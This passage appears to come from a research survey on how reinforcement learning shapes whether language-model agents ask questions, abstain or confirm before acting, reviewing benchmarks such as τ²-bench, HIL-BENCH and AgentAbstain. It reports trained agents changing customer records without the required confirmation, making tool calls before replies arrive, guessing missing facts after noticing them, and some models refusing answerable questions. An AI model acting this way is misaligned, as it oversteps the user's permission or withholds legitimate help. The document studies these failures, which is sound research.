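In the puzzle, runs near the boundary mostly learned everything or nothing. Of the 210 runs with varying rarity, 138 learned to switch on none of the nine test rules, 53 learned to switch on all nine, and only 19 fell in between. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict the odds before training from the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt uses the new action and wins. If each attempt wins this way with probability *w*, then *G* groups of *N* attempts give an expected count of

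$$D=G\left(1-(1-w)^N\right)$$

With about 35 successful groups, a run had an even chance of learning the switch. With 10, about one run in ten learned it, and with 80, about nine in ten did.

The same number of attempts can teach more in small groups than in large ones, because a second winner in a group adds little to the first. With 102,400 attempts in each run, 9 of 10 runs learned the switch with groups of 4, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256, even though the model found the hammer about as often in both cases. Showing 400 problems eight times instead of once also raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 10 out of 10, because each repetition gave the model another group in which to find the hammer.

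More training also worked in many of the cases that had seemed hopeless. For the switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, the researchers trained ten models with four times the original training budget and ten with eight times. Fifteen of the 20 runs learned the switch, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count. A switch ten times rarer than this one would need about 40 times the original budget for an even chance of being learned.

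### The count applied to asking

Suppose a simulated user answers questions and one rollout in 1,000 wins by asking. A group of eight rollouts then has a 0.8% chance of containing such a win, so about 40 of 5,000 groups would contain one. On the puzzle's curve, 40 such groups correspond to slightly better than even odds.

This assumes that every task has a gap that a question can fill. If only one task in twenty does, the same 5,000 groups give two successful ones, and the odds drop to about one in a hundred. Du and colleagues used more groups in their training run, about 8,100 groups of eight, but they had selected tasks that a model could already solve without asking anyone.

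If nobody answers, no rollout can win *by asking*, so the count of such wins stays at zero no matter how much the model trains. Likewise, when the chance of an answer was zero, no value of the missing fact could satisfy the payoff inequality.

The figure of 35 may not carry over to real agents. The puzzle models had between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters and a vocabulary of 108 tokens. Lower learning rates alone doubled or tripled the number of successful groups a run needed. The researchers also tried the puzzle on OLMo-3-7B, a real pre-trained model, but it won only 60% of ordinary games, so they could not train it this way.

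Asking a question also differs from reaching for a hammer, which is on a list of valid actions, because a useful question has to identify what is missing and somebody has to reply. The count also covers only problems in which the key, the familiar tool, cannot work. On the cache task, guesses can also succeed, and a successful guess receives as large an advantage as a successful question in the same group, so each successful group would do less to favour asking.

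In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that could ask for clarification when answering questions about financial tables. GPT-4o played a user who knew what each question meant. After fine-tuning on about 1,300 example dialogues, the model asked about none of the ambiguous questions in the test. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, without extra rewards for clarifying, raised the rate to 8.7%. With two such rewards it reached 87.3%. Each result comes from a single run, but they fit the lesson of the puzzle that a user who answers gives training something to reinforce, though a model that rarely asks may still learn slowly. Extra rewards have the same limit if they depend on behaviour the model rarely tries. In *Not Every User Says It All*, a bonus for recovering missing information was earned too rarely to teach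 the model to recover it.

A developer can also raise the count by making the model ask more often before reinforcement learning begins. The film quotation shows how much the starting rate can matter. Adding a prompt that encourages questions also takes less compute than training eight times as much.

### How updates spill over to similar tasks

An update changes weights that the model uses on every task, so it also changes behaviour on tasks outside the current batch. In one puzzle run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the rules during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned to try the other tool after a failure, and it did so on all nine rules.

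Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, measured such spillover directly in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks in which an agent chooses from a limited set of commands. They took a single training step on one action in one situation, then checked how the probabilities of actions in other situations had changed. They found a noticeable shift, which was strongest when the action was the same and only the situation differed. They call this effect gradient coupling, and it is a particular problem for agents because consecutive prompts often differ by only one new observation.

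They use it to explain why bad habits survive training. Consider an action that the model takes with probability *p* and that raises the chance of failure by *r*. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, its expected advantage, weighted by how often the model takes it, is

$$-p(1-p)\,r$$

Training should therefore discourage the action. But this correction is strongest when the action's probability, *p*, is one half, and it weakens as *p* rises above that, so updates that reinforce similar, better actions can outweigh it. In the reported runs, the model came to assign higher probability to some of its pointless repetitions.

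A question on a fully specified task is a flawed action in this sense if it lowers the chance of success. Suppose asking ends the episode, and the agent otherwise solves the task nine times in ten, so *r* is 0.9. The expression is then −0.081 for a model that asks in 10% of attempts and −0.009 for one that asks in 1%. Training would therefore discourage asking much more strongly when it is common than when it is rare.

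Coupling could carry this penalty over to tasks where a question is needed. "Add a cache that keeps prices for an hour" and "add a cache" have almost the same prompt, the same repository and the same first commands. In the extreme case, the model treats the two tasks exactly alike. If a question lowers the reward by 0.02 on every task, and an answer raises the chance of success by 0.6 only where the duration is missing, then asking raises the average reward only if more than one task in thirty omits the duration. Below that share, training would discourage asking even if the user always replied.

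In practice, a model can learn to tell the tasks apart, but may not do so reliably. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, trained a model to work out which object a shopper means. A scripted user always replied, each question reduced the reward by 0.1, and the final answer scored +1 if correct and −1 if wrong. After supervised training, the model asked the right number of questions in 98% of episodes. In one of the five GRPO runs that followed, it stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 training episodes. By the end of that run, it answered after a single question in 84% of the episodes that needed more.

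A second question was well worth asking when two objects were left, since a blind guess scores 0 on average and a question that identifies the right object leads to a score of 0.9. But only about one training episode in eleven needed more than one question. Updates from the other episodes, where the model was right to answer sooner, may have discouraged second questions even where they were needed, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

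Liu and colleagues reduced harmful spillover by also training the agent to judge whether its own actions were good or bad, which moves the model's internal representations of good and bad actions further apart. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this training and a related change to the prompt raised success on unfamiliar kinds of ALFWorld task from 69.7% to 81.5%. Training an agent to judge whether an instruction is complete might protect the habit of asking in a similar way, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this, and they measured household commands, not questions to a user. To test it directly, researchers could train the model for one step on a fully specified task, then measure how likely it is to ask when the same task has a detail missing.

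## Abstention before and after training on checkable answers

Training can also change how often a model abstains. Most experiments on this use single questions instead of agent tasks, but the incentive to guess is the same.

Let *q* again be the chance of success by guessing, which here is the chance that the model's answer is right. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0 and abstaining earns *r*. The expected reward for answering is then *q*, so a model should abstain only if *q* is below *r*. A pass-or-fail reward sets *r* to 0, and *q* can't be below 0, so abstaining never has a higher expected reward than answering, even for a model that is almost certain to be wrong. The agent with the price cache guesses right three times in ten, so reporting that the duration is missing would have to earn more than 0.3 to be better than guessing.

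A penalty for wrong answers also makes abstaining more attractive. If a wrong answer costs *w*, abstaining is better when

$$q < \frac{r+w}{1+w}$$

If *w* is 1 and *r* is 0, for example, the model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

On a question with no right answer, *q* is 0, so a guess and a refusal get the same score under a pass-or-fail reward. If a training set contains only solvable problems, the model is never scored on an unsolvable one, so any change in how it treats unsolvable problems must come from training on solvable ones, where a refusal always scores 0 and an answer sometimes scores 1.

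### Refusals after training on solvable mathematics

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured this spillover in four open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition problems with known answers, using proximal policy optimization, an older relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with a learned estimate of the expected reward. Each problem came with an instruction to put "I don't know" in the answer box if the model didn't know the answer. A correct answer earned 1, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0.

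The researchers had another model, o3-mini, make problems unsolvable by deleting a condition or making it vague. In one problem, somebody writes consecutive positive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the solver must work out which from the average of the rest, 35 7/17. In the original problem, the first number is 1, so the answer is 7. Without that condition, 21, 37 and 40 are also possible. A model trained in the usual way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

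Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable problems in UMWP, a set of math word problems, before training and 8% after. Refusal rates fell for all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions, and eleven of the twelve final rates were below 10%.

Training removed some abstention, but the models didn't abstain much to begin with, with initial refusal rates between 0% and about 20% averaged over the test sets. The grader counted a response as a refusal only if the answer box contained the exact phrase, so a model that explained what was missing and then boxed a number counted as guessing. Part of the fall may therefore come from models learning to always put a number in the box.

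Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones, on which only a refusal earned the reward. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable problems in UMWP. Its accuracy was 85% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 50% on 40 competition problems, compared with 90% and 57% after ordinary training. It also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, up from 9%. But the answerable questions in the tests were almost all mathematical, so the model may also have started refusing factual questions it could have answered, without this showing in the results.

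The right share of unsolvable problems depends on how well the model can recognise them. Suppose a model believes that a problem is unsolvable with probability *u*, and would solve it with probability *s* if it is solvable. Refusing earns *u* on average, and answering earns (1 − *u*)*s*, so the model should refuse when

$$u > \frac{s}{1+s}$$

With *s* at one half, the threshold is one third. A model that couldn't tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones should therefore never refuse when 10% are unsolvable, and always refuse when 50% are. Three of the four models learned to refuse at 10% while still solving most of what they had solved before, so they had learned to tell the two apart reasonably well. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 0.55 to 0.45. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, refused only 4% of UMWP's unanswerable problems after training with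 a 10% share, but about 90% of unanswerable questions on average with a 30% share. A 1% share had little effect on any of the models.

The training labels were also imperfect. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 13% of o3-mini's changes had failed to produce a valid unsolvable problem.

### Which stage of training reduces abstention

A finished model has usually gone through several kinds of training, and each can change how often it abstains. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state her weight. The main measure is abstention recall, which is how often a model abstains when a question calls for it. Another language model judges the responses, and its verdicts matched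 human labels 88% of the time. The judge counts clarifying questions as abstentions, along with answers that make their uncertainty clear.

The developers of Tülu 3, an open family of models, published a copy of the model after each stage of training. They started with Llama 3.1, a base model trained only to predict text, and fine-tuned it on example responses. They then applied direct preference optimization, and finally reinforcement learning with checkable rewards on mathematics and on instructions that a program can verify. Kirichenko and colleagues report these averages:

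| Stage | Abstention recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Abstention recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Preference optimization | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

Reinforcement learning reduced abstention recall by two percentage points in the smaller model and one in the larger. Preference optimization, the previous stage, had added ten points to each, and both finished models abstained more than the base model. These results are only weak evidence that reinforcement learning does much harm to abstention. They aren't strong evidence of harmlessness either, because this stage raised average accuracy by a point or less, and a longer run that taught the model more might also change abstention more.

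The averages also don't show a loss on questions whose context lacks a necessary detail, the kind most like an underspecified task. The 8B model's abstention recall on these questions dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning, and finished below the base model's. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data contained too few such questions. The gains on other kinds of questions may be partly due to practice, since Tülu's training data included examples from a collection that also supplies some of the test questions.

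The paper's best-known result is that models fine-tuned for reasoning abstain 24% less on average. This figure comes from two pairs of models. DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B has an average recall of 0.46, against 0.66 for the Llama model it was built on, and s1.1 has 0.43, against 0.71 for Qwen2.5 32B. The average drop is 24 percentage points, more than ten times the loss in the reinforcement learning stage of Tülu. But both reasoning models learned by imitating worked solutions, so their drop doesn't measure the direct effect of reinforcement learning, although DeepSeek-R1, which the distilled model imitates, did learn to reason through reinforcement learning.

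DeepSeek-R1 itself allows a closer comparison, because it shares a base model with DeepSeek-V3. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) tested both on Abstain-QA, a set of multiple-choice questions. V3 refused 31.2% of the unanswerable questions and R1 only 9.1%. R1 also refused fewer of the answerable ones, 0.2% against V3's 4.3%, and got more of them right. On a second test, the gap in refusals of unanswerable questions was smaller, with 58.4% for V3 and 52.2% for R1. These figures fit the argument that checkable rewards discourage abstention, but the two models also differ in other parts of their training.

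### Mentioning the gap and answering anyway

A model might fail to abstain because it overlooks missing information, or because it notices the gap and answers anyway. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with instruction-tuned versions of the same models. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the models to abstain if it was. The instruction-tuned models were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning models were worse at abstaining. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning fine-tuning. As with Tülu, that fine-tuning could have been imitation, reinforcement learning or both, and at least one of the reasoning models was trained by distillation.

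The reasoning models often identified the missing information. A judge model labelled each sentence of their reasoning, and the first mention of missing information came within about the first quarter of the text. The models then continued anyway, in some cases estimating a typical value for the missing number and calculating with it. Kirichenko and colleagues also found doubts in the reasoning followed by a definite answer. Giving s1.1 a larger reasoning budget made it more accurate on mathematics and science questions, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse.

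In an online experiment with 83 participants after exclusions, people took about as long over unanswerable questions as over answerable ones. Four reasoning models used more reasoning tokens on unanswerable questions, averaging 1,261 compared with 1,055 on answerable ones.

Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore designed a reward that charges the model for reasoning on after it has found the gap. If the reasoning has *n* sentences and sentence *k* is the first to mention missing information, the reward is

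$$R = 0.5 + 0.5\,\text{acc} - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

where acc is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model mentions the gap in its tenth sentence, writes thirty more and then guesses. It earns 0.125. If it abstains after the same forty sentences it earns 0.625, and if it abstains after twelve it earns about 0.92.

A model could also raise this reward by delaying the first mention of the gap, but none of the models did. The mention stayed at roughly the same point in the three models with about 4 billion parameters and moved earlier in an 8-billion-parameter model.

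Abstention improved in all four models, by 14.7% on average according to the abstract and by 0.175 according to the results section. It also improved when the reward was for accuracy alone, so the penalty for extra reasoning can't be the main reason. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and both reward schemes rewarded abstaining on them. The extra term mainly shortened the reasoning. On unanswerable questions, reasoning fell to 591 tokens with the term, compared with 1,170 under the accuracy reward alone. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03 with the term and by 0.02 without it. A plain length penalty cut the reasoning to 243 tokens but lowered accuracy by 0.09.

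Reinforcement learning on checkable answers with the accuracy reward increased abstention once the checker could accept an abstention as correct. Because 60% of the questions were unanswerable, a model could have scored well by refusing every question, but the small loss of accuracy shows that these models didn't. However, the test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training questions, and the prompt always mentioned that information might be missing.

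Reasoning can also affect abstention without any further training. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 13 models that can answer with or without thinking first, using the same weights. The unanswerable questions concern features added to the video game Minecraft after a cut-off date. When the models had no documents to consult, thinking reduced correct abstention by 14 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for eight models. In just over half of the lost abstentions, the model denied that the thing in the question existed. For example, when asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B replied that there was no such item and that it would therefore give none. The result depends on counting such denials as failures to abstain. When the models received relevant pages from the game's wiki, thinking made almost no difference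 on average.

### Paying for "I don't know"

If the problem is that abstaining earns zero reward, the obvious remedy is to reward it. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and *r* for "I don't know". Under this scheme, a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. They used GRPO to train two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option.

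| *r* | Chance needed to answer | Granite-3.3-2B abstains | Qwen-3-4B abstains | Qwen-3-4B's answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 61% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% | 64% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% | 82% |

With *r* at −0.5, a model needs only a 25% chance of being right for answering to earn as much as abstaining, and it can get that by picking one of the four answers at random. Neither model abstained. As *r* rose, both abstained more, and the answers Qwen still gave were more often right. With *r* at 0.3, Qwen's average reward was about 0.50. It would have earned 0.30 by always abstaining, and about 0.21 with the answers it gave after training at −0.5. It had therefore learned, at least roughly, which questions it could answer.

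Granite answered no questions when *r* was 0.3. When *r* was 0, it answered 21% of the questions and got 15% of all questions right, so about seven in ten of its answers were correct. GRPO may have made the collapse permanent, since a group in which every attempt abstains produces no update. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but these shifts are far larger.

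On open-ended mathematics problems, where abstaining was no longer one option in a list, rewarding abstention didn't work. Granite abstained on 0.03% of problems before training with *r* at −0.25 and on none afterwards, because the training had almost no abstentions to reinforce. Jha and colleagues next fine-tuned the model on data in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". This taught the model to say "I don't know" but not when to say it. After reinforcement learning with *r* at −0.5, it abstained on 39% of problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. It gave half as many wrong answers as the original model, but the model that never abstained got 66% right and 34% wrong. Under the same reward, the model that never abstained would have scored +0.32 on average, against about −0.1 for the model taught to abstain.

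Liang and colleagues gave a larger reward to abstentions that correctly explained what a problem was missing. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 4,600 worked examples, some of which showed this kind of abstention. They then trained it with GRPO on a mixture of problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. On an unanswerable problem, "I don't know" earned 0.3, and a correct explanation of what was missing earned another 0.7. On an answerable problem, a correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0, and "I don't know" −1.

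This reward teaches a model to recognise faulty questions, but not the limits of its own ability. If a problem is certainly solvable, the model earns at least 0 for a wild guess and −1 for admitting it can't find the answer. Jha and colleagues, in contrast, reward "I don't know" on any question. An agent needs both kinds of abstention, since it may lack a requirement that only the user can supply, or have everything it needs and still be unable to fix a bug.

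After this training, the model refused 68.1% of the unanswerable questions in the test, up from 9.4%, and correctly explained what was missing in 55.1%, up from 0.6%. It refused 20.4% of the answerable questions, up only slightly from 18.8%, and its accuracy on them rose from 48.8% to 57.2%.

The penalty for refusing answerable problems made a large difference. Suppose a model would solve a problem half the time if it is solvable, and can name the flaw if it isn't. Removing the penalty lowers the point at which refusing has a higher expected reward than answering, from a 60% chance that the problem is unanswerable to one third. In the experiment, a model trained without the penalty refused 82.4% of unanswerable questions, but also 36.2% of answerable ones.

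Liang and colleagues also trained a version without unanswerable problems. It had the highest accuracy on answerable questions, 67.5%, but refused only 4.4% of the unanswerable ones, less than the original model. Fine-tuning alone had raised the refusal rate to 51.9%. If this version's fine-tuning examples still included refusals, reinforcement learning removed most of that behavior; otherwise, the version never learned it.

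With reinforcement learning alone, the model refused 65.1% of unanswerable questions but gave correct explanations for only 8.5%. With fine-tuning alone, it gave correct explanations for 37.0%. The original model sometimes refused, which gave reinforcement learning some refusals to reinforce, but the model almost never named the missing fact. When its prompt contained five worked examples, one of them unanswerable, the original model refused 59.2% of unanswerable questions, so it already had much of the ability to refuse before training.

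### More refusals or better ones

A model can abstain on more unanswerable questions just by abstaining more on all questions. Thakur and colleagues therefore report both how often a model abstains on their 300 unanswerable Minecraft questions and how often it attempts the 700 answerable ones. Each model received five passages from the game's wiki as it stood before the cut-off date.

Other researchers had trained three of the tested models to abstain. Two of them, Trust-Align 3B and 7B, learned through preference optimization to answer only from the documents provided. The 3B model correctly abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its starting model. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, while every model without such training attempted at least 78.7%. It did not mainly decline questions it would have got wrong. The starting model scored 43.2%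 on the answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined, not much below its overall 49.1%. Part of the reason is that the benchmark also accepts answers from a model's own knowledge, which Trust-Align had learned not to use.

Liang and colleagues trained the third model with reinforcement learning. It abstained on 87.7% of unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of answerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking switched off and no special training to abstain, had the same abstention rate but attempted 78.7% of answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues conclude that training to abstain moves models along the existing trade-off between refusing and answering but doesn't improve it.

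That conclusion is a little harsh, because this model has only 3 billion parameters and had never trained with retrieved documents. However, much of its improvement came from its prompt. With the same prompt template, the starting model correctly abstained on 75.7% of unanswerable questions and attempted 75.9% of answerable ones. The training itself therefore raised correct abstention by 12 percentage points and lowered attempts on answerable questions by about 3 points, a far better tradeoff than Trust-Align's. The trained model's accuracy, counting refusals as failures, was 44.9%, compared with 49.1% for the starting model with the benchmark's standard prompt.

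### From single answers to agents

These experiments support part of the argument about agents. Models abstain less after training when abstaining earns nothing and every training problem has an answer, and they abstain more when the reward counts abstentions as correct. But a wrong answer to a question has no effect until somebody acts on it, whereas an agent that guesses may already have deleted a database table. If a correct deletion earns 1, a wrong one loses 9 and abstaining earns 0, the agent should go ahead only if it is at least 90% sure. The rewards in these experiments treat all wrong answers alike.

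An agent can also search for missing information, but this doesn't always make it better at recognising when information is missing. Thakur and colleagues let models request up to two more rounds of passages if the first five seemed insufficient. Across 40 combinations of model and thinking mode, average correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed, from 68.5% to 69.3%. After one search, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined a question about a new creature called the Sulfur Cube. After further searches, it found a page about the Magma Cube and answered as though they were the same creature. A coding agent could make the same mistake by copying an expiry time from a different cache in the repository. The experiment doesn't show whether the extra searches or the extra text caused the change, and the models were following a prompt rather than a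 policy learned through search.

Abstaining differs from asking for help mainly because an abstention in these tests gets no reply. Reporting that the cache duration is missing earns the agent *r* and leaves the cache unwritten, while asking a user who answers raises its chance of success to 0.9. The judge in AbstentionBench gives a clarifying question the same credit as "I don't know", so we can't tell from a high score whether the model would ask for the right fact or use the answer well. AgentAbstain is a benchmark for agents, but it also tests abstention. Rewarding questions that get an answer requires someone to answer them. The reward used by Liang and colleagues comes closest to rewarding good questions, because it is highest when the model names the missing fact, as a good question must. They tested it mainly on English question answering, and it is unclear whether the behaviour carries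 over to models that use tools.

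## Asking and confirming in agents that work over many steps

A model given a single question can only answer it or abstain. An agent on a longer task can also ask for a fact but act before the reply arrives, or have all the facts it needs but change a record without permission. Testing a model before and after training gives the best evidence that training causes such behaviour, but few experiments do this.

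### A lost "yes"

*Not Every User Says It All* includes one such comparison. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the retail tasks in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which another language model plays a customer. The agent looks up orders and changes records in a shop's database, and it is instructed to get the customer's explicit confirmation before any change. The reward depends only on whether the final database is correct.

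In some tests, the researchers blanked out parts of what the customer said. When the customer's "yes" was blanked out, the untrained model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead with the change 18% of the time. After training with GRPO, the model went ahead 78% of the time. Training also raised its success rate when nothing was blanked out, from 46.7% to 53.9%.

A reward that ignores confirmation can explain this result, but the absence of a user can't, because a simulated customer answered the agent throughout training. Customers who ask for a refund nearly always confirm that they want it, so the database is almost as likely to end up correct if the agent goes ahead as if it asks again. In the inequality *a*(*s* − *q*) > *c*, the difference between *s* and *q* is then close to zero, so even a small *c* makes asking again not worthwhile, although the customer would answer. If one customer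 in fifty changed their mind, always going ahead would lower the average reward by at most 0.02, however much damage the unwanted changes would do in a real shop.

The customers in these tests had agreed, so the trained agent guessed correctly. But an agent that doesn't receive the reply can't tell whether the customer said "yes" or "no, the other order", and would presumably go ahead in both cases.

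Requests for information declined less than requests for confirmation. An agent trained with partly inaudible customers asked again in 76% of the cases where it had missed a detail such as an order number or an address. The agent usually needs such details to update the database correctly, so asking for them can still raise its reward even when asking for confirmation does not. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from differently trained agents, but it suggests that counting all of an agent's questions together could hide the loss of its confirmation requests.

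### Asking without waiting

Kong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns*, study a setting closer to that of an agent with no user. They first trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The model earned a reward only for completing the task, had to issue exactly one command per turn, and had nobody to talk to.

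This model then became the teacher of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In on-policy distillation, the student makes the attempts and the teacher supplies feedback on every token. A token's advantage is

$$\log \pi_{\text{teacher}} - \log \pi_{\text{student}}$$

so the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher finds more probable than it does, and less likely to write what the teacher finds less probable. The student, too, trained only on ALFWorld.

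Kong and colleagues then tested both models on 800 τ²-bench conversations about airlines, shops and telephone service. The student's success rate fell from 41.5% before distillation to 6.6% after. It still wrote requests such as "Could you please provide your user ID?", but 94.3% of the messages containing a request also contained a tool call. When a message contains both, the testing software runs the call and doesn't deliver the text to the customer. In one conversation, the student asked for the customer's ID but, in the same message, looked up an example ID from the tool's documentation, and the lookup produced an error.

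A language model reviewed the conversations for premature calls, meaning calls that depended on information or permission the agent had requested and not yet received. Its verdicts matched a human reviewer's on 118 of 120 calls. The number of requests that reached the customer follows from the published counts of messages with and without a tool call:

| Model | Success on τ²-bench | Requests reaching the customer, per conversation | Conversations with a premature call |
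|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model before distillation | 41.5% | 2.8 | 0.5% |
| 30B teacher after reinforcement learning on ALFWorld | 46.0% | 2.6 | 0.4% |
| 4B student after distillation on ALFWorld | 6.6% | 0.4 | 55.8% |
| 4B student after distillation on ALFWorld and τ²-bench | 68.9% | 2.6 | 0% |

The teacher's result matters most for the argument about absent users, because the teacher is the model that had reinforcement learning with no user. It still asked customers questions and almost always waited for the answers, so sixty updates of such training didn't remove its habit of asking. Kong and colleagues give no τ²-bench results for the teacher before its reinforcement learning, so a smaller effect is possible. Habits are also less likely to carry over from ALFWorld to customer service than from a coding agent's training to its later work, because ALFWorld and customer service are much less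 alike.

Reinforcement learning may still have contributed to the student's failure. In a further experiment, Kong and colleagues compared the teacher's token probabilities before and after its reinforcement learning, and excluded from the student's training the 5% of tokens whose probability had fallen most or risen least. After 20 updates, the student succeeded on 29.9% of τ²-bench tasks, compared with 11.5% when it trained on all tokens, and 24.3% of its requests came with a tool call, compared with 97.1%. Excluding a random 5% of tokens did not protect the student in this way. The harmful feedback therefore seems to have been concentrated where reinforcement learning had made the teacher more critical, even though the teacher continued to wait for customers.

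Training without a user doesn't always have this effect. When the same 4B model learned from a teacher trained on mathematics problems with a Python tool, its τ²-bench score rose to 51.0%, possibly because it could finish a mathematics problem in plain text, while ALFWorld required a command at every turn. If so, it matters whether an environment permits a message without a command, even if nobody will read it. Golubev and colleagues' recipe for coding agents also requires a command at every turn and returns an error if there isn't one.

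A direct test of the argument would count the questions a model asks on underspecified tasks when a user is there to answer, train the model on tasks with no user, and then repeat the count. No one seems to have published such an experiment. The lost-confirmation result compares a model before and after training, but with a user present. The ALFWorld teacher was trained without a user, but there is no earlier score to compare it with. A good test would also record which questions were necessary.

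### How often released models find the gap

Tests of finished models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but they measure how often agents ask when they need to. HIL-BENCH gives the agent a tool for asking a person questions, with the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct standing in for the person. Llama compares each question with a list of the facts that annotators removed or obscured, and returns either the matching fact or "irrelevant question".

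The benchmark has 300 tasks, half of them changes to large software projects and half SQL database queries. The tasks contain 1,131 gaps, of which 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. One query, for instance, must count "quick pit stops" in motor races without any definition of "quick". Many gaps become visible only once the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in SQL tasks when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the written instructions. An agent that asks all its questions before starting would therefore miss most of the gaps.

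Trinh and colleagues tested four models from early 2026, all in the same agent program. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Tasks | Passes with all facts supplied | Passes when it must ask | Gaps found | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
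| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

GPT-5.4 could do most of the SQL tasks when given all the facts, but when some were missing, it found fewer than a quarter of the gaps. More than half the questions it asked were relevant, so its main problem was asking too seldom. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's problem was instead that almost three quarters of its questions were irrelevant. No model found even 40% of the gaps in those tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models fall back there on common engineering practice, which offers a plausible guess for almost anything.

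To penalize both kinds of failure, Trinh and colleagues combine the share of gaps found (recall) and the share of questions that were relevant (precision) in a score called Ask-F1:

$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

An agent that asked fifty questions, four of them relevant, and filled four of five gaps would score 14.5%. The best score was 57.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6 on SQL.

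The pass rates make the models seem to ask less often than they do, because one unfilled gap is enough to fail a task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps would find all four in 14% of attempts. The relevance figures may also be somewhat too low, since a sensible question about something the annotators hadn't listed counts as irrelevant. The share of gaps found is a better measure of how often these models guess, and it is low for every model on software and for both GPT models on SQL.

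Low scores could mean that training removed the habit of asking or never taught it, and the benchmark can't distinguish between the two. Low scores don't show that models can't learn the skill, because Trinh and colleagues also improved a smaller model's questions by rewarding good ones.

### How often released models stop

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on a wider range of reasons not to act. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, which makes it right to go ahead with only one of them. In one pair, the agent must write a briefing from the approved 2024 draft of a law. In the version where it should stop, the file is marked as the 2024 version, but the official register lists 2025.

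An agent passes a pair only if it completes one task and abstains on the other. A refusal or a clarifying question counts as abstaining unless the agent has already taken the critical action. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25% on average.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Models acted correctly on 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and abstained on 59.1% of those they should have stopped. Opus 4.7 was the only model better at abstaining than at acting.

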